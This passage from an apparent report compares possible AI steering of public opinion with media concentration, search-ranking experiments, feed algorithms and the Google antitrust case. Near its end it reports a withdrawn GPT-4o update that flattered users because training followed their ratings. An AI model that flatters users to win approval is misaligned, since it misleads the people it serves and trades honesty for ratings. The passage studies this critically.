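| Responsiveness, μ, and own aim, κ | Published constitutions and reports of particular changes | No numerical estimate of either |

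*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reviews the evidence on stubbornness, which predates modern chatbots. The evidence on how quickly shifts fade is inconsistent. Rahman and colleagues measured brief shifts, while Teng and colleagues reported lasting ones, and these results would imply very different values of w_learn.

The strength of an assistant's pull may also change with use. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. If trust increases influence, α would rise over time, and single-conversation experiments would underestimate it.

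Comparing AI with human persuaders gives a rough idea of how α relates to w_soc. In a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, ordinary people trying to change minds in text conversations moved opinions by 4.7 points, champion debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. But these persuaders were strangers to the participants, whereas a sister who argues for staying near the parents shares years of history with the person she is persuading and will still be in their life after the conversation ends.

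Estimating μ and κ would require a record of how a developer's values and the public's change over time. Researchers could ask successive versions of a model and random samples of the public the same questions, then see whose answers change first. If the model's answers change after the public's, that would suggest a high μ, although the same events could have caused both changes. Changes in the model's answers that follow a new owner or company strategy would suggest a high κ.

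Until such measurements exist, the equations allow almost any outcome. With C = 0.5, E = 0 and w_learn = 0.10, a developer's pull of 0.10 moves the public average to 0.25, while a pull of 0.001 moves it to 0.005, too little for most surveys to detect. No experiment has lasted long enough to show which pull is closer to the real one.

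## What concentrated newspapers and broadcasters did to public opinion

Most chatbot experiments have followed people for no more than a few months. Researchers have tracked television's effects on voters for much longer, in one case for nearly 25 years. Press and broadcasting companies are also the closest precedent for a few firms supplying much of what the public reads and hears.

Comparing audiences can't show how newspapers and broadcasters changed public opinion. In a survey from 2000 and 2001, 37.5 percent of people who had watched Fox News in the past week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2 percent of everyone else. Fox may have persuaded some of them, but Republicans may also have preferred Fox. Researchers therefore look for cases where chance gave one place more exposure to a channel than a similar place.

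### Fox News, town by town

Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. Local cable companies had room for a limited number of channels, and each made its own deal with Fox. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had taken over a company that signed early, offered the channel in 32.5 percent of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5 percent. Neighboring towns got Fox News in different years for reasons that had little to do with their politics.

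DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used this accident to compare 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. In earlier elections, the Republican share had followed similar trends in both groups. Only about 35 percent of households could get the channel, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes in the 2000 election, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida.

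A small change in a town's overall vote can reflect a large change among the few residents who watch a channel. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News convinced 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, if everyone who remembered watching in the past week counts as a viewer. The estimate rises to 11 to 28 percent if only people who watched for at least half an hour at a time count. Republican candidates for the Senate also gained 0.7 points, although Fox had covered few of their races, so viewers seem to have moved toward the party and not just toward Bush. The effect was smaller where cable systems carried more channels, which gives some support to the idea that competition limits a broadcaster's influence.

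Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found in *Bias in Cable News* that nearly 40 percent of the places the earlier study treated as lacking Fox News in 2000 actually had it. With better records, the estimated effect falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox News, so Martin and Yurukoglu used a different source of chance variation, the channel's place in the lineup. Cable companies often gave new channels the next free number, and people watch low-numbered channels more. Where Fox News's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among those who watched more for that reason, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. Satellite customers, who have the same lineup nationwide, did not watch more Fox News in places where cable companies had given it a low number, so the companies don't seem to have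 favored it where people already liked it. The same method gave an estimate near zero for the liberal channel MSNBC, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

The researchers then simulated who watches cable news, how viewers' politics change and how they vote. Without Fox News, the simulated Republican vote share was 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because the audience grew and the channel moved further right. These figures depend on many more assumptions than the 0.3-point result, since nobody has observed the country without the channel. In the simulation, rival channels also pushed their audiences apart, because viewers came to prefer the slant of the channel they watched and then watched more of it. The channels' combined influence on elections would have been much larger if one company had owned them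 all.

### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

In the 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's Italian television network, later called Mediaset, showed soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sports, but no news programs. Berlusconi said he had no plans to enter politics until 1992 or 1993. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019) examined whether early access to the network's channels affected how people later voted.

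In 1985 the network had 1,710 transmitters and reached about half the population. Hills and mountains blocked the signal in some towns but not in others nearby. The researchers used engineering software to calculate the signal's strength in Italy's 8,100 municipalities. They then adjusted for how strong it would have been without obstacles, so the remaining differences came from chance features of the terrain.

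When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party, Forza Italia, did about 1 percentage point better in towns that had received his television channels early. The gap lasted through five elections, until 2008. Nearly everyone could watch the channels by 1990, so the gap came from only a few extra years of viewing. The effect was close to 10 points among people who first got the channels before the age of 10 or at 55 or older, the groups that watched the most television.

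Chatbot experiments have not shown shifts in opinion that last nearly this long. If a change in opinion faded by 3 percent a day, as in the earlier calculation, almost nothing would remain after a year. Durante and colleagues suggest that the channels affected more than opinions. People who had the channels as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults, took less interest in politics and were less active in voluntary associations. Forza Italia was especially popular among less educated and less engaged voters. Older viewers became attached to the network and later watched its newscasts, which favored Berlusconi.

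By 2013 the towns with early access to Mediaset no longer favored Forza Italia, but they gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a populist party with very different policies. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) found no sign in surveys that Mediaset's viewers had become more conservative. Berlusconi's commercial choices had therefore influenced voting for decades without any political message, but he had not planned that influence, and it later helped a rival.

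### Owners and audiences

An owner who wants to keep customers may have to tell them what they already believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested this on 429 American daily newspapers. They identified phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The more a newspaper used the Republican phrases in its news coverage, the further right it scored.

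Readers' politics explained about 22 percent of the variation in slant among newspapers in the same state. Owners explained about 4 percent, an estimate too small to distinguish from zero. Newspapers had a financial reason to follow their readers, since moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would have cost the average paper about 18 percent of its variable profit. The relationship between slant and readers' politics remained when the researchers predicted those politics from local religiosity, which a newspaper is unlikely to change. This suggests that the relationship didn't arise just because newspapers shaped their readers' politics. In the notation used earlier for AI developers, these newspapers had a high μ because they mostly followed the public.

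In September 2017, the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of American television stations, bought the Bonten Media Group, which had ten stations with their own local news programs. Other stations in the same markets covered the same communities and events, so a change at the Bonten stations alone would suggest that the new owner was responsible. Transcripts show that the Bonten stations raised the share of airtime for national politics by about 3 percentage points and cut the share for local politics by about 1.5. Their language on national politics moved to the right by about one standard deviation, measured across local stations. They lost about 600 viewing households, compared with a typical audience of 25,000, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

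Sinclair did not simply follow its audience, partly because of cost. It can produce a political segment in one studio and show it across the country, whereas Gentzkow and Shapiro mostly measured articles that newspapers had written themselves. Sinclair's new stations also gave more time to scandals involving Donald Trump, which suggests that saving money mattered as well as ideology. Another reason is that people also watch local news for weather, sports and crime, so few leave when the politics changes. Viewers may still leave slowly, since stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer viewing households than their local competitors, although Sinclair may have bought weaker stations to begin with.

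A study of many owners can also find little average effect even if a few owners have a large one. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) examined 216 purchases by the three largest owners of local stations. Sinclair reduced coverage of local events and politicians by around 10 percent, Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and Gray made no clear difference. Viewers barely responded in any of the three cases. Owners can therefore change what an audience sees, but a company's size doesn't reliably predict the direction of the change.

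Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News was far more conservative than it would have been if it had tried only to attract the most viewers.

After the businessman Vincent Bolloré took over France's Canal+ Group in 2015, radical-right guests' share of airtime on its news channel CNews rose by nearly 15 percentage points from a baseline of 7.4 percent, according to *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022). Many journalists left, and those who stayed largely adapted to the new editorial line for almost no extra pay, according to *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025).

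### Prat's measure of media power

Audience size alone is a poor measure of an owner's power, because viewers who also read two newspapers may notice a slant that viewers with no other source would miss. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media company's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased.

A source's attention share is 1 for a voter who uses nothing else, one-half for a voter who uses two sources, and so on. The average across all voters is the source's total attention share, *a*. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, give an example with three equal groups of voters. The first group watches only Channel 1, the second watches Channel 2 and reads Newspaper 1, and the third reads Newspaper 2 and two news websites.

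| Source | Voters reached | Attention share, a | Maximum power, a/(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Channel 2 or Newspaper 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| Newspaper 2 or either website | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/8 |

A source's maximum power is the largest lead it could erase if voters believed everything it told them. Suppose a candidate would win 75 percent to 25 under unbiased reporting, a lead of 50 points. If Channel 1 turned a third of voters against that candidate, support would fall to 75 × 2/3 = 50 percent, a tie. If only a quarter of voters were this gullible, Channel 1 could turn only a twelfth of all voters, and its power would drop from 50 points to about 9.

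The measure can also show the effect of a merger. If one company bought both Channel 2 and Newspaper 1, it would control all the second group's news and have the same power as Channel 1, even though the two outlets would reach no new voters.

Kennedy and Prat calculated attention shares from a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The leading news organization had a share of about 12 percent in the average country, while the BBC had 34 percent in the United Kingdom. The formula implies that the BBC could in theory erase a lead of about 52 points. This is an upper limit on its influence and does not account for the rules that require the BBC to be impartial. Poorer and less educated people in the survey used fewer sources, which leaves them more exposed to any one owner.

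Concentration can also make it easier for politicians to control the news. Prat explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* that a politician who wants to suppress a story must compensate every outlet for the scoop it gives up, so the cost rises with the number of independent outlets. Leaders stay in office for about five years on average in countries where the top five newspapers have less than 75 percent of the audience, and for more than ten years where those newspapers have a larger share. This is only a correlation, and long-serving leaders may reduce the number of independent newspapers.

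### The era of three American networks

ABC, CBS and NBC dominated American television from the 1950s until cable spread in the 1980s. If each had held a third of the audience, the concentration index used earlier would have been 3,333, compared with 3,968 for visits to chatbot websites in October 2026. However, people in the network era also had local newspapers and radio.

The networks' evening newscasts gave Democrats and Republicans many of the same stories at about the same time, so people who disagreed about a policy could at least start from the same reported facts. But the three networks presented a similar, narrow range of views despite having separate owners, much as rival AI models can lean the same way. All three wanted the largest possible audience, depended on advertisers and owned stations that needed government licenses, so they had reasons to avoid offending large groups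 of viewers.

The networks also relied heavily on officials. In August 1964 they relayed the US government's account of a second North Vietnamese attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. That attack almost certainly never happened, but Congress authorized military force within days. Reporting on the war became more skeptical as officials and members of Congress began to disagree in public. The government probably influenced the direction of war coverage more than the networks' owners did.

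It is hard to establish how much the networks changed people's opinions, because almost the whole country watched the same newscasts. But television reached different places at different times, and DellaVigna and Kaplan cite research finding that its expansion between 1940 and 1972 reduced voter turnout. That result doesn't show whether television moved people's views in a common direction.

### Ownership caps, fairness duties and public broadcasting

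Governments have tried to spread ownership across competing outlets and to require balance within each outlet, approaches that CEPR's *Preserving media pluralism* calls external and internal pluralism. Many have also funded public broadcasters.

American ownership rules kept ABC, CBS and NBC from merging, according to Prat. In 2024 a company could normally own only one of the four most-watched stations in a local market, and its stations could reach no more than 39 percent of the national audience. Martin and colleagues detected no loss of political knowledge after the three large owners bought stations. They point out that each purchase changed only one of several local news stations, and argue for keeping local competition.

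Regulators have had more trouble with companies that own several kinds of media. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, introduced an index covering television, radio, newspapers and the internet. The index gave the New York Times and the much smaller Staten Island Advance equal weight in New York, and a court rejected it. British regulators used attention shares when Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky in 2017. The European Commission had found that the deal posed no threat to competition. The British competition authority calculated that Sky and Murdoch's newspapers would together have about 10 percent of the public's attention to news. It recommended allowing the purchase only if Fox sold Sky News, but the deal never went through.

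From 1949 to 1987, a US rule called the fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it encouraged stations to avoid controversy. Political talk radio grew rapidly after the rule ended, but this may also have been because music had moved to FM and satellites had made national programs cheaper to distribute. The rule began and ended for all stations at once, so researchers can't compare affected stations with unaffected ones. It applied to broadcasters using the public airwaves, so it probably would not have covered a cable channel like Fox News.

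Under France's rules on balance, regulators monitored politicians' speaking time but not that of activists and commentators, according to the University of Mannheim's *After Takeover, French TV Channels Broadcast 50% More Far-Right Opinions*. An owner could give politicians balanced airtime and still fill the rest of the schedule with guests from one side. A French court later told the regulator to reconsider its decision not to act against CNews.

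Public broadcasters were among the top three news organizations in 27 of the 36 countries Kennedy and Prat studied. The researchers found no sign that these broadcasters narrowed the gap between people with many news sources and people with few. Some were much more independent of government than others. Public broadcasters also may not keep their audience. Italy's public broadcaster, RAI, offered far more news and educational programming than Mediaset did, but by 1987 Mediaset's audience was about as large as RAI's.

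### Where AI models resemble the press and where they differ

Local news viewers accepted a change in political coverage partly because they also wanted the weather and sports. A chatbot combines even more services, so someone who relies on it for coding has little reason to leave because of how it weighs careers against duties to parents. A developer can also spread its costs as Sinclair does, by training one model and offering it in every market.

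A developer may meet less resistance from its staff than a television owner does. Bolloré needed journalists and hosts to carry out a new editorial policy, and many left. A few employees at a developer can rewrite a system prompt without replacing anyone, although deeper changes to a model take more people and time.

Slant is also harder to detect in private chatbot conversations than in broadcasts. Anyone can record a newscast, and researchers used 7.4 million transcript segments to measure the changes at Sinclair's stations. Researchers can send test questions to a chatbot, but they usually can't see the answers other people get. Tailoring makes slant even harder to detect, because two siblings may get different answers to the same question. In the British experiments, tailoring added little to persuasion, so it may matter mainly because it hides slant.

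Newspapers and news channels often have a recognizable editorial line, while a chatbot may present its answers as neutral. But knowing about a slant may protect people less than they expect. DellaVigna and Kaplan note that Fox News's conservatism should have been clear by 2000, yet the channel's effect did not shrink over the next four years. A visible slant still helps people decide what to avoid and helps critics see what to answer.

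Editors choose the day's stories and can draw a country's attention to crime or immigration. Chatbot users usually choose the subject themselves, so developers have less control than editors over what the public discusses. But people often get a chatbot's answer just when they have a decision to make. If the eldest child asks only a chatbot about the job abroad, the chatbot's attention share for that decision is 1, even if the child gets all other news and advice elsewhere.

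## What search engines and social media feeds show

Search engines and social media feeds are more like chatbots than newscasts are, because software chooses what to show each person and few users know how it chooses. Researchers have tested how search engines and feeds affect people's politics. Google's long lead in search is also some evidence about whether competition can weaken a dominant source of information.

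### Reordering search results

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, of the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, published five experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reproduced the full paper for a US Senate committee in *America's Digital Shield*.

In four of the experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. They read short biographies, picked a candidate, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw pages favoring Gillard first, another saw pages favoring Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favored neither. Everyone then picked a candidate again. In three of these experiments, the researchers disguised the bias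 by moving one page that favored the other candidate near the top.

The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 national election. The researchers recruited 2,150 undecided voters and gave each of them rankings that favored one of the three main candidates. The percentages below leave out the control groups.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose the favored candidate before | Chose the favored candidate after | Relative increase | Showed no sign of noticing |
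|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 102 | 45.6% | 67.6% | 48.4% | 75% |
| San Diego 2 | 102 | 44.1% | 72.1% | 63.3% | 85% |
| San Diego 3 | 102 | 44.1% | 60.3% | 36.7% | 100% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 50.1% | 68.6% | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India | 2,150 | 33.9% | 37.4% | 10.6% | 99.5% |

Epstein and Robertson emphasize the relative increase, which makes the effect look larger. In the online American experiment, a relative increase of 37.1 percent amounted to 18.6 percentage points, and in India one of 10.6 percent amounted to only 3.6 points. They also report a figure of 19.8 percent for India, but that figure leaves out 56 people who had moved away from the favored candidate, and excluding people because of how they responded would make almost any message look more persuasive.

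The effect was probably smaller in India because voters already knew the candidates. On a scale from 1 to 10, Indian participants rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8, while the online American sample rated theirs at 1.9. The relative increase was also about half as large among the few Americans in that sample who said they knew the candidates well. Rankings may therefore matter most for little-known candidates and new issues.

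The researchers measured preferences right after a single search session, and they acknowledge that the effect could be brief. They expect repeated exposure to strengthen it. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a later study from Epstein's group, reports that shifts grow when people see several pieces of similarly biased content. But voters in a real campaign also see advertisements, news and friends' posts that push the other way.

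People who noticed the bias moved at least as far toward the favored candidate as people who didn't, much as in Fisher's experiment with slanted chatbots. The researchers probably undercounted those who noticed, because they asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered participants. They didn't ask about bias directly because the question could have suggested it.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 Americans on three other subjects: artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. After the search, the number of people holding the favored view rose by 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent, respectively. On artificial intelligence, it rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 participants. The researchers admitted only people without strong opinions on the subject, so the results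 don't show that rankings can change settled views. Epstein and Li cite 15 earlier reports of full or partial replications, about half of them from Epstein's group.

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes an experiment that added a direct-answer box to biased search rankings. The relative increase was 48.7 percent with the box and 44.1 percent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, people who saw the box opened about a fifth fewer pages. A direct answer may therefore lead people to check fewer other sources, even if it adds little persuasion.

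### From a mock search engine to Google

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest lead a search company could overturn by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the relative increase. With 80 percent online, 10 percent of them undecided and a relative increase of 25 percent, the result is

0.80 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

With the 10.6 percent from India, it would be about 0.8 points. Some elections are that close. But the Brookings Institution's *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* points out that the formula treats all undecided voters as equally easy to influence, and that many people don't use search engines to research candidates.

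Epstein later made a much stronger claim in an article for ProMarket, writing that Google "has likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The similar figure in the 2015 paper, nearly a quarter, is the share of national elections that end with a margin under 3 percent. It indicates how many elections a biased search engine might be able to change. Neither that figure nor the experiments, which used a mock search engine with rankings the researchers had chosen, are evidence that Google's rankings favored anyone. Chatbot persuasion experiments likewise show what a developer could do with its model, but not whether any developer has done it.

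Evidence of actual bias has to come from audits, in which researchers collect and examine real results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which software confines people to content they already agree with. These findings weaken the fear that Google secretly shows each voter a different picture of politics. But a search engine without filter bubbles could still tilt everyone's results the same way, and that kind of bias matters most for steering public values.

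Even if researchers measured a tilt in search results, they would still need to work out its cause. If most well-known newspapers criticize a candidate, a ranking that favors well-known newspapers will look hostile to that candidate without anyone at Google intending it. Epstein and Robertson describe another way an unintended tilt could arise. Popular pages rise in the rankings, high rankings win a candidate more supporters, and the new supporters make the candidate's pages more popular. This loop would be co-evolution without steering, at least until the company learned of it and chose not to intervene.

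### Slanted sources and flattery in AI search

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) applies the same idea to AI search. The researchers chose ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, because many people know little about it. They randomly gave participants search material for or against ranked-choice voting, and had the AI use a neutral or highly flattering tone.

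The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Participants who had already encountered ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both, which fits the American and Indian results on familiar candidates.

Slanted AI answers had more influence on people who regarded machines in general as reliable judges, but less on people who already trusted AI. These findings seem to conflict, and the experiment did not randomize either belief. Perhaps people who trust AI use it more and have learned when to check it. Whatever the explanation, a survey showing that the public distrusts AI would be a poor guide to how much slanted answers influence people.

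An AI answer also hides more of what was passed over than a ranked list does. Someone who doubts a search engine can scroll down to the lowest-ranked pages, as participants in the earlier experiments could. When an AI system reads thirty pages and summarizes five, its answer doesn't show the user what the other twenty-five contained.

### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

Social media companies use software to choose and order the posts in each user's feed. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. This greatly changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization.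 Other experiments in the same project also changed what users saw without changing their attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues ran a different test on X, Elon Musk's social network, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and the rest had used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching to the algorithmic feed separately from the effect of switching away from it.

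| Share of participants who | Kept the chronological feed | Gained the algorithm | Kept the algorithm | Lost the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

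People who were switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. That is close to the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries (0.14), but it came from weeks of use rather than a single text. People who were switched away from the algorithmic feed hardly changed (0.02). Their group was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

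The algorithmic feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many by news organizations. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both. The algorithm also led some people who moved to it to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts appear in the chronological feed too, so people who later switch the algorithm off keep seeing them.

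This could explain why removing the algorithm had no effect at Meta. Facebook and Instagram users had already spent years with an algorithm that helped them choose whom to follow, and three months without it did not undo those choices. The length of the experiments can't explain the difference, because Meta's lasted longer than X's.

Several other explanations remain possible:

- People who had chosen X's chronological feed may have been unusual. They were older and more educated, and used X more for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality.
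- The two projects measured somewhat different things. Neither found an effect on partisanship or hostility between parties, while the effects on X were on views about current issues, which may change faster. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities could take much longer to shift.
- X's algorithm favored one side. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might engage people just as much without moving the average.

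Two other kinds of experiment suggest that feeds can affect even long-time users. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which a browser extension moved hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in X's algorithmic feed, which affected how people felt about the opposing party. They also cite research in which people left Facebook entirely in 2018 and became less polarized. Unlike changing the feed, leaving a platform removes the accounts people follow as well as the algorithm.

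The experiment took place after Musk bought the company, but the findings don't establish that he made the algorithm favor right-wing content. An earlier study found that it was already promoting such content in 2016. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the right-wing tilt could have come from an effort to hold users' attention.

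The X results also matter for how researchers test chatbots. Suppose a chatbot has led the eldest child to read certain career writers and join an online group for people working abroad. If researchers took the chatbot away for a month, the child would still have the writers and the group. So if a study found no change, the chatbot could have had no effect, or its effect could have outlasted its use. Researchers would learn more by recruiting people who have rarely used a chatbot, while such people can still be found, and giving one to a random half of them.

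### Google's default contracts

According to Epstein and Li, Google handles about 92 percent of searches outside mainland China, and no rival handles more than 4 percent. If competition corrects dominant sources of information, it should have had time to do so in search.

Google pays phone and browser companies to make its search engine the default, which people use unless they change a setting. Its contract with Apple covered all versions of the Safari browser and gave Apple 36 percent of Google's net advertising revenue from searches made in Safari, according to trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2024). The contract ran until 2026, with options to extend it to 2031. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who had started a rival search engine, testified that such payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place".

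The US government and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, after a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. He found that Google did this through exclusive contracts with the companies that distribute search engines.

Google disputes this account of its success. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) argues on the company's behalf that people use Google because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality. Both explanations can be partly true. People are less likely to change the default when the product is good, and the default leaves rivals with fewer users to learn from, which makes it harder for them to improve.

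Judge Mehta chose remedies in September 2025 and explained the final terms that December in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google must share some search index information and user data with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results and text ads. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to require screens where users choose a search engine. He also refused to ban all payments for default placement, because he expected a ban to harm the companies that receive them. But 9to5Mac reported that Google can't make revenue sharing depend on keeping one of its services as the default for more than a year, so rivals can make an offer every year.

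The remedies also cover AI products, although the lawsuit began two years before ChatGPT appeared. Mehta reasoned that chatbots had become a threat to traditional search engines and that Google should not be able to extend its dominance from search to chatbots. The government wanted to include any product that uses generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images or other content, while Google wanted a narrow list. Mehta chose to cover products with a main function of answering questions on a wide variety of topics, which includes Gemini but not the AI features of a photo app. AI companies can also benefit from the remedies as competitors, and Mehta named OpenAI among those that should have little trouble renewing their right to Google's data.

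Both Google and the government have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole judgment and argues that "competition on the merits" is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) defends the data sharing and the inclusion of AI products, and asks the court to reconsider banning payments for default placement. The states warn that without such a ban, Google could use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

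This history is mostly discouraging for anyone who relies on competition to prevent steering. Two presidential elections took place between the lawsuit and the final judgment, and the appeal continues. If Google's results had tilted toward one party, the case would have come too late to help, and the court could decide it without checking the results for a tilt. Some remedies could even spread a tilt, since a rival that shows results supplied by Google also shows Google's ranking.

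Google does now face a serious challenge from chatbots, as optimists can point out, but chatbots are a new technology rather than a better search engine, and Google itself runs the second most visited one. The Google case also shows that a default can matter even when an alternative is free and a few clicks away. Most X users in the feed experiment had likewise stayed with the default feed. A developer whose assistant comes preinstalled on a phone has a similar advantage, and most of its users will probably keep the assistant's default behavior too.

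### What outsiders can observe

Search results normally disappear once the user closes the page. Epstein and Li argue that nobody could find out after a close election what voters had seen, and they want permanent systems that save what real users see. Test searches from a researcher's own computer are a weak substitute, because a company could show biased results only to the undecided voters it expected to influence.

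Researchers who study feeds have had to choose between working with the platform and staying independent of it. Academics who worked with Meta could change what users saw on Facebook and Instagram, but the company's involvement raised doubts about how far the results apply elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues studied X without its help. They paid participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and 599 people ran it at the end of the study. The researchers had to trust most of the other participants to say truthfully whether they had stayed on their assigned feed. X could also have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling anyone.

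The Google judgment does little to help such researchers, because a company must show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising to receive data. A university team that wanted to check the rankings for political slant would probably not qualify. To compare the advice a chatbot gives different groups, researchers would need either volunteers willing to share private conversations or data that only the developer holds.

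## Whether ideology, profit or government pressure sets the direction

If researchers got the data they need and found that chatbots were moving the public toward personal ambition, they would still have to explain why. The developers' owners or staff may believe in ambition, users may reward answers that encourage it, or a government may have demanded it. Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern.

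| What sets the direction | How rival models should compare | When a model's values should change |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology of owners or staff | They differ by owner | After a change of owner or leadership |
| Profit | They converge on what users reward | When ratings, use or revenue point elsewhere |
| Government pressure | They differ by jurisdiction | After political demands |

Shared training text can also make rival models lean the same way, so their similarity is good evidence for the profit explanation only if users reward the trait the models share.

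### What owners and staff believe

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed American technology entrepreneurs for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. The entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution and social issues but conservative on regulating business. The survey predates ChatGPT and covers founders across the industry, so it is only a rough guide to the views of the people who train chatbots today.

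The social views in that survey resemble the left-leaning answers most chatbots gave the Washington Post in 2026. But the politics of American staff can't explain why similar answers came from DeepSeek's model, which was trained in China, or from Arya, whose owner wanted a conservative model.

Most stated missions are too general to test. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but this does not determine what its model should tell an eldest child who has a job offer abroad. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) even presents selling advertisements as a way to serve that mission.

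A narrower aim may have more effect on a model's answers. A German consortium designed a small model called Teuken to reflect European values better than models trained mainly on English. In the comparison by Buyl and colleagues, Teuken's answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers at the progressive end. This fits the designers' aim, but Teuken is only one model, and its different mix of training languages could have had the same effect without anyone choosing a political position.

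An owner's influence is most obvious on subjects the owner cares about. Musk objected to particular answers from Grok, and those answers changed. But an owner sees very few of a chatbot's answers and probably has no opinion on most of the family quarrels and career choices that users describe. On those subjects, the owner's ideology may matter less than the scores used in training.

### What users reward

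A company that trains its model on users' ratings can affect the model's advice about families without having any view on the subject. If people give higher ratings to answers that take their side, training makes those answers more common.

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a good test because the company's stated values conflicted with its users' ratings. OpenAI's specification explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company's final checks before launch included no test for it, so nothing enforced the rule when trial users liked the update. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over a personality problem even if user tests look good.

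This episode fits the profit explanation, and so does the company's reversal, since a chatbot that praises everything embarrasses the company. But a charity that trained its model on the same ratings would have had the same problem, and it might have chosen them too, because ratings cost little to collect and are a plausible measure of quality.

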